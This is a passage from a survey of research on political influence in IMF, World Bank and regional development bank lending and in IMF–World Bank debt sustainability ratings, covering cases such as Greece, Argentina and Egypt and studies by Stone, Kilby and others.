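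Programs exist only where a government wanted one and the IMF agreed. When no program began, the data do not show which of them was unwilling. Stone therefore estimated both decisions together:

chance that a program starts = chance that the government wants one and the IMF approves it

If a government's decision to apply and the IMF's decision to approve were independent, a 25 percent chance of applying and an 80 percent chance of approval would lead to a program 20 percent of the time. So would a 50 percent chance of applying and a 40 percent chance of approval. Telling these cases apart requires variables that affect only one of the decisions. Stone assumed that past programs, income per person and recent elections affect only the government's decision, and that US aid and the quality of a country's economic reporting affect only the IMF's. Under these assumptions, other things being equal,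 more frequent program starts just after elections imply that governments are more willing to apply then, and more frequent starts in countries with US aid imply that the IMF is more willing to lend to them.

Stone fitted this model to 14,440 country-months in which no program was already under way. Governments were 42 percent more likely to apply in the year after winning an election. Recipients of US aid were 39 percent more likely to win approval, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Neither aid from other rich countries nor voting with the United States at the UN made a detectable difference. The voting result fits the earlier point that a country can agree with the United States without being important to it.

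The 39 percent figure depends on the assumption that US aid does not affect a government's wish to apply. If aid recipients apply more readily because they expect easy terms, the model will wrongly count their eagerness as IMF generosity. Stone also reports that early versions of the model gave unstable results until he added a few variables with strong effects. Adding more variables after that did not change the findings.

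### Fewer conditions for important countries in trouble

Stone then used the two estimated probabilities as measures of each side's bargaining power, in a regression that explains the number of categories on 2,794 test dates. The regression lets the effect of US aid depend on how exposed the borrower is to a financial crisis. For a country with average administrative capacity, each extra unit of aid changes the logged number of categories by:

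0.002 − 0.000014 × trade − 0.000027 × debt service − 0.000043 × short-term debt

A typical borrower has trade of about 67% of national income, debt service of about 18% of exports, and short-term debt of about 10% of all foreign debt. At those values the terms almost cancel, and US aid makes little difference. For a more vulnerable country, with values of 100%, 35% and 20%, the terms add up to −0.0012, so more aid goes with fewer conditions.

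Among highly vulnerable countries with capable governments, a one-standard-deviation increase in US aid cut the number of categories of conditions by a third, for example from six to four. Among countries that were safer than average on all three measures, aid was associated with more conditions, about 20 percent more where administration was weak, although few programs fell into this group. In countries that received no US aid, vulnerability had no effect on conditions.

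These results also count against Vaubel's theory. IMF staff did not impose more conditions on governments in greater danger, and the governments most eager to borrow received fewer conditions. Democracies and coalition governments got somewhat narrower programs, which suggests the staff adjusted programs to what a government could get through its own political system.

Stone argues that the on-and-off pattern is hard to attribute to a missing variable, because that variable would have to matter only for vulnerable countries that receive US aid. This makes his evidence stronger than a simple correlation between aid and conditions. But direct American help could produce the same pattern, because the US is most likely to send it to an important country during a crisis, and it can shrink the problem left for the IMF.

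The prediction that the United States always pushes for leniency also has exceptions. In 1997 it insisted on intrusive financial conditions for Indonesia and South Korea over the objections of other directors. Some researchers attribute this to lobbying by US firms, whereas Stone's theory assumes that private interests have little reason to lobby because the IMF's ordinary policies already suit them.

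Easing a loan's conditions is only one way to help a borrower. Stone notes that in Mexico and South Korea the important question was how much the IMF would lend, while in Russia, Ukraine, Argentina and Turkey American pressure led the IMF to enforce its conditions less strictly. His book *Controlling Institutions* therefore tests the theory at each stage of a program, from the loan's size to its conditions and their enforcement. It combines the IMF's records with archives, interviews and accounts of five crises: Mexico in 1994–95, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Russia in 1998, and Argentina in 2001.

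Stone also argues there that a leading state in decline needs to show more restraint, because other members have less reason to tolerate its exceptions. He thought the United States was doing the opposite and had already damaged the IMF's legitimacy. In 2008 he had pointed to countries that were building up their own reserves to avoid borrowing from the IMF, which had so few borrowers that it planned to cut its payroll by 15 percent. The following year, during the global financial crisis, members agreed to triple its resources. The shortage of borrowers may therefore have been due as much to the good years before the crisis as to lost legitimacy.

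### A rule to limit exceptions

The IMF has tried to restrict its own discretion over very large loans. Each member can normally borrow up to a limit set as a percentage of its quota. Before 2002 the IMF exceeded this limit case by case, under a clause for "exceptional circumstances". According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2024), a study by the IMF's internal watchdog, critics worried that this practice put the IMF's money at risk and treated members unequally. Under the policy it adopted in 2002, a country that wants to exceed the limit has to satisfy four criteria:

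- It has an exceptionally large need for foreign currency.
- Its debt is sustainable, by a stricter standard than for ordinary loans.
- It has good prospects of borrowing from private lenders again.
- Its program has a reasonably strong chance of success.

The policy also requires staff to consult the board earlier than usual and to evaluate the program after it ends.

At first the IMF kept the old clause and used it to approve a few loans that did not meet every criterion. From 2009 the criteria applied to every loan above the limit, and the clause fell out of use. The IMF then had no open way to make an exception. If an important country failed a criterion, the IMF could refuse the loan, decide that the country met the criterion after all, or change the criterion.

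In May 2010 the IMF agreed to lend Greece €30 billion, more than 30 times Greece's quota, alongside €80 billion from other euro-area governments. IMF staff could not conclude that Greece's debt was sustainable with high probability, as the lending criterion required. When the board approved the loan, it also changed the criterion to exempt cases where a country's failure could spread through the international financial system.

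This looks like the kind of override Stone describes, because the IMF relaxed its rule during an emergency in a country that mattered to powerful members. But European governments had the most at stake, since their banks held much of Greece's debt. The case may therefore better fit Copelovitch's argument that borrowers do well when all the large shareholders care about them. IMF economists also had professional reasons to fear contagion less than two years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and some might have recommended the exemption without pressure.

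When the IMF removed the exemption in 2016, it also created a "gray zone" for countries whose debt its staff consider sustainable, but not with high probability. These countries could now receive very large loans under certain conditions. *Main Findings*, a chapter of the 2024 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes this as an effective relaxation of the debt criterion. It adds that higher limits on normal lending in 2022–23 let some programs avoid the exceptional access policy altogether.

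The IMF made most changes to the policy in response to particular countries, and has reviewed it as a whole only once, in 2004. The evaluators concluded that this made the IMF look biased. They also found that the stricter rules had not produced better programs. They examined 38 loans approved between 2002 and mid-2023, and only about a third succeeded, a similar share to ordinary loans.

### Argentina

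Argentina received the largest loan in the IMF's history. Its president, Mauricio Macri, met the managing director, Christine Lagarde, in early May 2018, and within about a month the two sides agreed on a $50 billion program, which they raised to $57 billion in October. IMF staff placed Argentina's debt in the gray zone, so the loan would have needed the contagion exemption under the 2010 rules and the old clause under the 2002 rules. Macri lost the 2019 election, and many Argentines believed that the IMF had been trying to keep him in office.

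The evaluators reported that some IMF staff thought management was too involved in setting the terms, and that "public signs of key shareholders' support" and very positive statements by important directors had strengthened this impression. In *Challenging IMF Decisions As Politics Surfaces As a Mounting Influence* (2025), Frank Vogl, a member of the Bretton Woods Committee, takes this to mean that people inside and outside the IMF believed the United States was pushing hard for a large loan. He is probably right about what people believed, but the quoted passage does not name a country or show that pressure changed the loan.

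In April 2025 the IMF approved another loan to Argentina, of $20 billion over four years, although the country still owed it more than $40 billion. That October, shortly before elections that were very important to President Javier Milei, the US Treasury agreed its own $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank. Argentina was almost certainly important to the Trump administration. But the IMF had its own reason to lend, because Argentina was its largest debtor and a default would have hurt it. The evaluators had warned in 2024 that the IMF's wish to avoid missed repayments affected how it dealt with Argentina, Egypt and Ukraine, which all owed it large debts. If American pressure helped to produce the 2018 loan, it may also have influenced the 2025 loan indirectly, by leaving the IMF with a debtor it could not easily abandon.

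Egypt's 2024 loan raises a similar question. The IMF first discussed lending $3 billion, then announced $8 billion, while the European Union and the United Arab Emirates also sent large sums. Vogl attributes this to Western and Emirati governments wanting Egypt's cooperation during the war in Gaza. Egypt's economy was also in serious trouble, which the war was making worse.

### How much the cases prove

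The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reports pervasive criticism that staff "reverse engineer" their assessments in such cases, deciding first that a loan should go ahead and then finding that the country meets the criteria. The office found no direct evidence of this. Its evidence suggests that staff and management thought the programs had a reasonable chance of success and presented the risks clearly to the board. The office also suggests that staff may lean toward approving loans for career reasons, even without outside pressure, which is closer to Vaubel's theory than to Stone's.

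The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, presents the same evaluation as showing that political pressures shaped the policy (*New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism*, 2025). The IMF's board responded that the IMF had generally struck a good balance between rules and flexibility (*The Chair's Summing Up*, 2024). The group and the board each had an interest in their interpretation. The evaluation supports the view that the IMF adjusted its rules to fit particular countries, but leaves open which governments, if any, made it do so.

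Individual loans are also a poor test of Stone's prediction that exceptions go to countries that are both important and vulnerable. Every country that asks for a loan above the normal limit is in serious trouble, so all of these cases meet the vulnerability condition. Most are also well known because they seemed political. Researchers would need to compare these borrowers with equally troubled countries that mattered less to the United States, including any that the IMF discouraged from applying. The regressions make that kind of comparison, though only with rough measures of importance and need.

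Case histories can, however, reveal what a regression would miss. In Greece's case, the IMF rewrote a general rule, which then applied to other borrowers, rather than relaxing one country's conditions. A study that compared Greece with those borrowers under the new rule would count them as treated alike and miss the favor to Greece.

The evaluators propose bringing back an exceptional-circumstances clause for rare cases in which a country fails a criterion but the IMF still considers a loan strategically important. A majority of the board would have to approve the exception openly. The United States would then need public support from other members, whereas today a generous reading of the criteria may be enough.

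## World Bank and regional development bank lending

The IMF usually has one program in a country at a time, but a development bank may have many projects there at once. Its management and staff can favor a government by lending it more money, preparing its projects faster, asking for fewer reforms, or continuing to pay when the government breaks its promises. Researchers have studied each of these kinds of favor separately. The economist Christopher Kilby wrote or co-wrote much of this research, so fewer independent teams have checked the findings than the number of papers suggests.

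### How much a country receives

*US Politics and World Bank IDA-Lending* (Andersen, Hansen and Markussen 2005) describes several cases in which US wishes seem to have affected World Bank lending. The Bank stopped lending to Chile under President Salvador Allende in the early 1970s, and a US Treasury report later cited this as a successful use of American influence. The Bank's aid to Pakistan rose from $226 million in 2001 to $860 million in 2002, after Pakistan became a key US ally in the war in Afghanistan. Neither case is conclusive. The Bank said it suspended loans to Chile because the government had nationalized foreign property without adequate compensation, and the war next door may have increased Pakistan's need for aid.

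A donor can steer a bank's lending without a board majority if the bank depends on the donor's money. *World Bank Independence* (Fleck and Kilby 2005) models a donor that decides how much money the bank has and a bank that divides it between two borrowers, which are identical except that the donor favors one.

Suppose the US government ideally wants the bank to lend $80 million to Verania and $20 million to Kaldoria, while the bank considers them equally deserving. Without a bargain, the bank splits whatever it receives equally. The United States provides $100 million, and each country gets $50 million. But the United States could offer $130 million if Verania gets $90 million and Kaldoria $40 million. The United States would be closer to its ideal, and the bank would have 30 percent more to lend, so both might prefer this deal. Verania's share would rise from 50 to 69 percent.

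The tilt should be larger when the donor has more bargaining power, as it does during the negotiations held every three years over new money for the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's arm for the poorest countries.

Fleck and Kilby tested the model on 110 countries from 1968 to 2002, using each country's share of the money the Bank paid out each year. They controlled for population, income, trade and private capital flows, and for aid from Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. These five donors have little power at the Bank and a reputation for giving aid on humanitarian grounds, so if the Bank lent to a country because it needed help, they would probably be giving it aid too.

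Countries that bought more American goods received a larger share of World Bank lending. A rise of one standard deviation in a country's share of US exports, from 1.0 to 3.9 percent, was associated with a rise in its share of lending from 1.1 to 1.7 percent. A similar rise in its share of US aid was associated with a much smaller increase, from 1.1 to 1.2 percent.

The results differed between US administrations. The table shows how a country's predicted share of World Bank lending changed when its share of US exports rose by one standard deviation, and whether the link still held when Fleck and Kilby limited the influence of extreme cases.

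| Administration | Share of Bank lending | Survived without extreme cases | Link with US aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson (1968 only) | 1.3% to 2.5% | No | None |
| Nixon (1969–72) | No significant change | – | None |
| Nixon and Ford (1973–76) | 1.2% to 1.8% | No | Positive |
| Carter (1977–80) | 1.2% to 1.8% | No | Positive |
| Reagan (1981–84) | 1.2% to 1.9% | Yes | None |
| Reagan (1985–88) | 1.2% to 2.8% | Yes | Negative |
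| George H. W. Bush (1989–92) | 1.1% to 2.2% | Yes | None |
| Clinton (1993–96) | No significant change | – | Positive |
| Clinton (1997–2000) | 1.0% to 3.7% | No | None |
| George W. Bush (2001–02) | No significant change | – | None |

Fleck and Kilby report in their summary that the export link survived in only two administrations, but in their detailed results they describe three. They interpret the changing link between Bank lending and US aid as a change in tactics. The Bank lent more to the countries that received US aid under Carter, but less to them in Reagan's second term. The later pattern suggests that the United States was using the Bank in place of its own aid.

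Some of this variation may be due to chance. The paper tests five measures of US interest in each of ten periods, 50 tests in all, and only the export measure gives a fairly steady result. Exports are also an ambiguous measure of political interest. World Bank loans often pay for imported equipment, so borrowing more may lead a country to buy more from the United States. On the other hand, the study leaves out Israel and, after 1978, Egypt, two countries of great importance to US foreign policy, so it may miss some of the strongest cases of US influence.

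Andersen and colleagues looked only at IDA, from 1993 to 2000, with data on up to 76 countries. IDA is a demanding test because its lending is guided by a formula that takes account of a country's income per person and staff ratings of its policies, institutions and past projects. Like Thacker in his study of the IMF, Andersen and colleagues measured closeness to the United States by the UN votes that the State Department considered important.

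An increase of one standard deviation in agreement with the United States, or 20 percentage points, was associated with $33.8 million more in IDA commitments, where the average was $140 million. The standard error implies a range of roughly $9 million to $58 million. A one-standard-deviation improvement was associated with $17.8 million more for human rights and $23.8 million more for health and literacy. Agreement with the United States was not significantly associated with whether a country received any IDA money, but only six of the 76 countries never did.

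The main difficulty is that the staff ratings were secret, so the regression could not include them. If governments that voted with the United States also had better policies, the apparent effect of votes might have been an effect of ratings. Andersen and colleagues responded with two pieces of evidence. First, the Bank had published which fifth of the ranking each country fell into in 2001, and the best-rated and worst-rated fifths had both voted with the United States about 47 percent of the time. Second, votes from two years earlier predicted lending better than more recent ones. That fits a process in which the Bank considers the previous year's votes when it decides what to commit in the following year.

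These are good answers, but the result still depends on which votes are counted. Eric Neumayer earlier found no political effect on IDA lending when he used all General Assembly votes and measured agreement with rich donors in general. Andersen and colleagues and Fleck and Kilby also mainly compare different countries with one another, so their results are more vulnerable than those of the Council-seat studies to lasting differences between countries that the controls miss.

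### How fast the money arrives

Kilby (2013), in *The political economy of project preparation*, found that the World Bank prepared projects substantially faster for countries that were geopolitically important, especially to the United States. Because the Bank did not publish the dates on which it began work on projects, he used stochastic frontier analysis, which splits what a regression leaves unexplained into ordinary noise (positive or negative) and a part that can only be positive. He treated the unobserved preparation time as the positive part and examined which countries had less of it. According to Devpolicy's summary of the study, also titled *The political economy of project preparation* (2013), approval was faster for countries that voted with the United States on important UN resolutions, held a temporary Council seat, or had a director on the Bank's board.

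Faster preparation helps explain why favored countries often receive more loans but not larger ones, as Dreher and colleagues found for temporary members of the Security Council. Suppose Verania has three $100 million projects in preparation, and the Bank would normally approve one a year from 2011 to 2013. The United States wants Verania's support in 2012, so the Bank speeds up the third project and approves it that year too. Verania gets three loans instead of two over 2011 and 2012, an increase of 50 percent, but the average loan is still $100 million and the total by the end of 2013 is still $300 million. A study of loan size or three-year totals would not detect the favoritism.

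Loan size is also harder to change unnoticed than preparation time. The cost of a road or a power plant largely determines how much a government needs to borrow, and the Bank's appraisers and directors would see an inflated figure. Nobody outside the Bank knows how long a project should have taken to prepare. A government in a hurry may also care more about the date than the amount, especially before an election.

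The Bank can also vary its timing after the board has approved a loan, because it pays out the money over several years. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *With a little help from my friends*, found that money for investment projects generally arrived faster in countries aligned with the United States at the UN. Before competitive elections for a country's leader, payments sped up further if the government was aligned with the United States and slowed if it was not.

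This contrast makes ordinary explanations less convincing. Governments everywhere try to finish projects before an election, but that would speed up payments to America's opponents too. A friendly government might be better at spending the money quickly, but it would need to be especially good at it just before elections. Payments also help separate informal influence from votes. The board votes on whether to approve a loan, so if two countries have the same approved loans and the friend of the United States gets its money sooner, the board's vote did not cause the difference.

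Kilby (2014), in *Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes*, found that projects with longer preparation were significantly more likely to receive a satisfactory rating. Staff may spend longer preparing difficult projects, which would bias a simple comparison, so he used only the differences in preparation time that came from political factors unrelated to a project's quality. If the estimate is right, a government that gets its project early because of its political connections may also get a worse project.

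Kilby (2025) found little evidence that politics affected where World Bank projects were located, but significant patterns consistent with political influence on how they were carried out. This fits the earlier work on payments, in which politics also had its effect after the main decision to lend.

### Conditions and their enforcement

Some World Bank loans fund a government's general budget rather than a particular project. The government agrees to policy reforms in return, much as it would under an IMF program. The Bank used to call these structural adjustment loans and now calls them development policy loans.

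Writers on aid had long suspected that the Bank enforced these reforms selectively. It repeatedly released money to Zaire and Senegal in the 1980s and early 1990s although they had not met their conditions, and critics could explain this only by American and French pressure. Kilby tested the suspicion more broadly in a 2009 study of adjustment loans and found that payments depended less on a country's economic performance if the country was politically important to the United States. If two governments signed similar agreements and missed the same target, the one more important to the United States would be more likely to be paid.

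Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found that the Bank also favors countries aligned with the United States when it writes loan conditions, asking them for fewer and less burdensome reforms. They attribute this partly to staff who anticipate what US officials want. The finding agrees with the evidence on IMF conditions and is open to one of the same objections, that staff may ask less of governments whose policies they already like.

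In *Do domestic politics shape US influence in the World Bank*, Kersting and Kilby later re-tested several earlier findings, including those on faster payments before elections and on World Bank lending more generally, to see when the United States uses this influence. The American effects came largely from years of divided government, when the president's opponents controlled Congress. One explanation is that a president who cannot get an aid budget through Congress uses the Bank as a substitute.

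This would help explain why Fleck and Kilby found such different results under different presidents. The export link was most robust from 1981 to 1992, when Republican presidents faced a Democratic House of Representatives. The explanation fits Nixon and Ford less well. They also faced a Democratic Congress, but in their years the export link depended on a few large trading partners. Under Ford, the Bank also lent more to countries that received US aid, so its lending was not a substitute for that aid.

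### Limits on American influence

By 1981 the United States had voted against 112 World Bank loan proposals because of the borrowers' human rights records, and the board approved every one. These defeats show how weak the formal US vote is on individual loans, but they are less useful as evidence of informal influence. Catherine Gwin, who wrote a history of US relations with the Bank, argued that US officials could stop a proposal before it reached a vote. If so, the 112 were the loans that they had failed to stop earlier or had not tried to stop. Some of the votes may also have been meant mainly for Congress.

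Lending to countries on the Bank's executive board gives clearer evidence of limits. In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found that developing countries on the board received more than twice as much from the IBRD, the Bank's arm for middle-income countries, as those that were not, an average difference of $60 million. They thought informal boardroom norms were a likelier cause than the votes. They found no significant advantage in IDA.

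Kevin Morrison's 2013 study of IDA suggests why. Countries on the board received more IDA money than others until 1989, but not afterwards. Over the same period, the staff ratings became more important in deciding how much each country got. Morrison found no sign that board members had kept their advantage by getting better ratings. A written formula seems to have made it harder for directors to help their own countries.

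But the formula may not have restrained the United States as much. Andersen and colleagues found that votes with the United States still brought more IDA money from 1993 to 2000, after the board members had lost their advantage. The two studies use different methods, so the comparison is rough. Still, the formula may have protected the Bank from a director asking for favors but not from a government that provided about a fifth of IDA's new money.

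Research on four multilateral development banks also found that staff ratings of countries' institutions explained lending better than measures of donors' strategic interests did. If the ratings are free of political bias, this is evidence against the view that powerful states control most lending.

Kilby and McWhirter (2020), in *The World Bank COVID-19 Response*, compared pandemic loans with ordinary loans that the World Bank approved between April and June 2020. Temporary members of the Security Council received larger ordinary loans, and countries that voted with the United States on important resolutions received more such loans. Neither factor had a significant effect on pandemic lending.

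The comparison is useful because the same institution made both kinds of loan in the same months. Perhaps shareholders cared more about containing the virus than about rewarding friends, or the Bank moved too quickly for anyone to interfere. But three months of data could easily miss a moderate effect. The larger ordinary loans to Council members also break the pattern in which favored countries get more loans but not larger ones.

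### Japan and the Asian Development Bank

Lending by the Asian Development Bank (ADB) can help show whether other powerful states behave like the United States. Japan and the United States are the bank's two most influential donors, and its president is by custom Japanese. In *Donor Influence in Multilateral Development Banks*, Kilby (2005) studied how the ADB divided its money among developing Asian countries from 1968 to 2002. He found that donors had significant influence, and a comparison with the World Bank suggested that their interests mattered relatively more at the ADB. The ADB gave inconsistent weight to humanitarian need, partly because China and India, the region's largest countries, received little.

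Lim and Vreeland (2013), in *Regional Organizations and International Politics*, applied the Security Council test to Japan, using ADB payments to 24 countries from 1968 to 2009. Temporary Council members received more from the bank, especially after 1985, when Japan became more assertive there. Japan has no permanent seat on the Council, so it has reason to want the goodwill of Asian members. Lim and Vreeland argue that Japan's imperial past also makes it awkward to buy influence openly in Asia, and that working through the bank makes that influence less visible. The result extends the pattern beyond the United States, but 24 countries supply only a few Council terms.

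### China as shareholder, rival and borrower

China's position in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) resembles that of the United States in the World Bank. Kaya, Kilby and Kay (2021), in *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as an instrument for Chinese influence?*, found that countries close to China had no better access to AIIB loans, and that countries economically distant from China had better access. These results don't fit a simple theory of favoritism, which would predict more loans for China's friends.

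They call this remedial multilateralism, meaning that a state uses an international bank to fill gaps in its own economic relations. On this interpretation, the result does not show that the AIIB is independent, because China may want to reach countries where its own trade and lending are weak. The same data would fit a bank that simply lent where other Chinese money was scarce. The usual regression, which tests whether friendly countries get larger loans, cannot distinguish the two explanations.

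In 2023 the AIIB's communications chief, a Canadian, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. An internal AIIB review found no evidence of undue influence on the bank's decisions, but the bank had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Schneider and Cottiero (2025) compiled data on 20 lenders with mainly autocratic members, covering 143 recipient countries from 1967 onward. They argue that autocratic leaders use these lenders to weaken outside pressure for democracy, not necessarily to spread autocracy for its own sake. If this is right, a group of governments can steer lending toward its shared political interests even when no single state dominates.

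China may also affect the World Bank from outside, by giving borrowers another source of finance. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that World Bank loans carried 15 percent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Aid from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had a similar effect only for better-off borrowers, and that effect disappeared after about 2000.

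Hernandez reasoned that the Bank had to offer easier terms to keep its borrowers. He also considered the opposite possibility, that the Bank might have demanded more reforms if Chinese money left a country with too much debt (Maroof 2020, *Assessing the Impact of Chinas Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*). The direction of Hernandez's result supports the competition explanation, but Clark and Dolan found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the Bank's conditions were. Competition would also require the Bank's staff to believe that a government could replace their loan with a Chinese one, and they may doubt it.

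A large borrower may have influence of its own. China kept borrowing from the World Bank long after it could raise money elsewhere. Kersting and Kilby (2020), in *Hidden Dragon?*, suggest that this borrowing gave China leverage, because the Bank relies on steady new lending and on the repayment of old loans. For instance, China could threaten to cancel projects without needing more votes. This reverses the usual relationship, in which the shareholder with the most money has the power and the borrower needs the loan.

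## Political bias in technical assessments

As the World Bank relied more on staff ratings to divide IDA money, directors found it harder to favor their own countries. But ratings restrain favoritism only if the staff who assign them treat countries alike. Researchers have tested whether they do mainly by studying debt sustainability analyses, reports in which IMF and World Bank staff jointly rate a poor country's risk of failing to pay its debts. The two institutions publish most of the method, so researchers can compare the rating a country received with the rating the method implies from its figures.

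The ratings have large consequences. According to the IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), some of the poorest countries can get grants from IDA instead of loans if staff rate them at high risk. Other development banks also tie their lending to the ratings. When a country renegotiates its debts, the analysis has helped determine how much its creditors must give up. Private lenders also pay attention to the ratings, and *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2026) notes that the credit rating agency Moody's often cites them to justify its own downgrades.

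### How staff rate a country's debt

Staff first forecast the country's growth, exports, government revenue and borrowing. They then classify its debt-carrying capacity (how much debt it can safely bear) as weak, medium or strong. The classification depends on the country's economic growth, its foreign reserves, the money its citizens abroad send home, world economic growth, and the World Bank's rating of its policies and institutions.

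Each group has its own limits, which the IMF and World Bank's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), a set of staff slides, lists as follows:

| Measure of external debt | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of debt, as a share of national income | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Present value of debt, as a share of exports | 140% | 180% | 240% |
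| Yearly payments, as a share of exports | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Yearly payments, as a share of government revenue | 14% | 18% | 23% |

Present value is what future payments are worth today. The framework discounts them by 5 percent a year, so $100 due in ten years without interest counts as about $61. Loans on easy terms therefore count as less debt than commercial loans of the same size. The IMF and World Bank derived the limits from past debt crises, choosing values that balance false alarms against missed crises.

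Staff compare the country's figures with these limits over the next ten years, first in their main forecast and then in stress tests, which add shocks such as a fall in exports. The comparison leads to one of four ratings:

- Low risk: the country stays within every limit, even in the stress tests.
- Moderate risk: it exceeds a limit only in a stress test.
- High risk: it exceeds at least one limit in the main forecast.
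- In debt distress: it has already missed payments or restructured its debt, or is about to.

Suppose Verania has medium capacity and external debt with a present value of 38 percent of national income. Staff expect the debt and the economy each to grow by 5 percent a year, so the ratio stays at 38 percent. A stress test pushes it above the 40 percent threshold, so Verania is at moderate risk. With a growth forecast of 4 percent, the ratio would pass 40 percent in the sixth year and Verania would be at high risk. Staff could change the rating by lowering one forecast by one percentage point, while still following the formula.

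Staff use judgment in several parts of the assessment, including the forecast, and have some discretion over which framework applies to a country near the income cut-off. *Getting Debt Sustainability Analysis Right* (Henning 2026) cites the economist Brad Setser's comparison of Ghana, which staff assessed under the low-income framework, with Sri Lanka, which they assessed under the framework for richer borrowers. After restructuring, Sri Lanka's target for public debt was 110 percent of national income and Ghana's was 55 percent.

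Staff may also override the formula and publish a different rating if they explain why. Henning reports that their judgment changes the formula's signal in about 20 percent of cases. In Ethiopia's 2016 analysis, for example, debt exceeded one limit in the main forecast, which would normally mean a high-risk rating. Staff kept the rating at moderate, arguing that the borrowing was financing investment that would raise the country's capacity to repay, and that Ethiopia owed much of its debt to official lenders on easy terms and had few ties to global markets. Finally, staff decide separately whether a country's debt is sustainable, and the current framework has no formula for that decision.

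There are good reasons to let staff depart from the formula. Henning notes that models of this kind miss about a third of crises and raise false alarms about as often. In a typical year staff rate more than a third of the countries at high risk, but according to the IMF and World Bank, only about 5 percent of those fall into distress within two years. The institutions' own review found that judgment generally improves the ratings, though it adds false alarms when staff use it to account for distant risks. Because overrides can be justified, a test for political bias has to compare how generously staff override the formula for different governments.

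### Who benefits from overrides

In *Room for discretion?*, Lang and Presbitero (2018) used internal data on all 377 analyses of low-income countries between December 2006 and January 2015. They applied the formula of the time to each country's figures and compared the result with the official rating. If the formula put a country at high risk but staff published "moderate", that counted as an improved rating.

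Countries politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders were more likely to receive an improved rating. The advantage was larger in election years and when the formula's result was not clear-cut. Lang and Presbitero also found that bureaucratic incentives affected decisions to override the formula.

This design avoids one of the main problems in the lending studies. A researcher studying loans has to estimate how much a country needed, but here the formula supplies the benchmark, so two countries with the same figures should get the same rating. It also makes sense that discretion would matter most in borderline cases, where an override is easiest to defend.

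But staff are supposed to override the formula when they know something it leaves out, and they may know more reassuring facts about allies than about other countries. A government close to the United States might be able to count on a rescue from Washington, which would make default less likely. Lang and Presbitero's method also takes the staff's forecasts as given. If staff had helped a friendly country by raising its growth forecast, the formula would already have produced the better rating, and the method would have recorded no override. It could therefore understate favoritism as well as overstate it.

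Outsiders may find it hard to repeat the exercise for the sustainability verdict. In 2026 the IMF and World Bank revised the framework and added a formula for that verdict, although staff will still make the final decision. The new version should take effect in the second half of 2027. Most IMF directors backed temporarily withholding the new model's cut-off points and its results for individual countries, according to Shafaq News' *IMF, World Bank revise debt risk assessments*. The IMF wants time to gain experience with the method, which is reasonable for an untested model, but until the figures are published, outsiders cannot tell when staff have overridden them. Graf von Luckner's *Lifting the hood of the LIC-DSF to revamp its accuracy and transparency* argues that a number of the choices inside the existing formula also lack transparency.

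### Closeness to the United States and to China

Cheng and colleagues studied the same question over more years and included China. Their January 2026 draft covers 1,013 analyses of 78 low-income countries from 2005 to 2024. They scored each rating from 1 (low risk) to 4 (in debt distress) and estimated how it varied with the country's closeness to each power in the previous year, measured by UN voting distance and aid received. They controlled for debt, growth, reserves, foreign investment and the balance of payments.

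The table converts their coefficients into changes in the odds of a worse rating. The last column comes from a second version, which merges analyses of the same country in the same year and adds controls for World Bank and IMF lending.

| Change in the country's relations | Main estimate | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| One unit further from the United States in UN votes | +83% | +137% |
| Twice as much US aid | −15% | −8% |
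| One unit further from China in UN votes | −51% | −45% (not significant) |
| Twice as much Chinese aid | +4% | +4% (10 percent level only) |

If Verania had a 40 percent chance of being rated at high risk or worse, moving one unit away from the United States would raise that chance to about 55 percent. Countries close to the United States got better ratings in both versions. The evidence that countries close to China got worse ratings is weaker in the second version, although Cheng and colleagues describe the results as substantively the same.

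The two findings based on UN votes may also partly duplicate each other. The method places every country on a single line, so for a country between the United States and China, any move toward one is an equal move away from the other. The draft estimates the two effects in separate regressions, which cannot show whether closeness to China matters once closeness to the United States is held fixed.

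The figures for aid are separate evidence, but Chinese money may worsen a country's rating for non-political reasons. The study controls for the amount of external debt but not its terms, and commercial loans push a country toward the limits faster than cheap ones. The formula also ignores what the money pays for. Huang and Wu (2026) point out in *IMF与世界银行重修DSF*, an article on the framework's revision, that a loan for a railway and a loan for wages count the same in its core measures, and that much Chinese finance goes into transport, energy and other infrastructure. Chinese officials have long complained that the analyses are too quick to call a debt unsustainable. A method that undervalues investment could rate China's borrowers harshly even if the staff were indifferent to China.

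Another limitation is that the study's ratings regressions have no country or year fixed effects, only region effects and markers for the framework's 2013 and 2017 reforms. The result could therefore come from lasting differences between countries in the same region, or from a shared trend in debts and UN votes. Missing data also reduce the sample to 680 analyses for UN votes and 365 for Chinese aid, and the researchers had not yet coded about 100 analyses from 2014 to 2021.

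Cheng and colleagues found no sign that members of the Security Council got better ratings, more positive reports or more optimistic forecasts, although Council seats gave the strongest evidence on lending. They take this as evidence against direct American pressure and suggest that staff have absorbed the major shareholders' views. It could also mean that the link between ratings and closeness to the United States comes from something the controls miss, since that problem affects the Council test much less.

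A better rating may not always be a favor. A high-risk rating can bring grants, and a government renegotiating its debts may welcome a pessimistic analysis because its creditors then have to forgive more. Henning cites work by Pijus Virketis that found IMF forecasts for countries in restructuring were much too pessimistic. A government friendly to Washington in that position might want its help in getting a worse rating.

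### Tone and forecasts

The draft also examines the wording of the reports and the accuracy of their forecasts. Cheng and colleagues used a language model trained on financial text to classify each executive summary as positive, neutral or negative. Countries whose UN votes differed more from those of the United States got fewer positive summaries. Countries that received more US aid got more positive summaries, though this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Neither measure of closeness to China made a difference.

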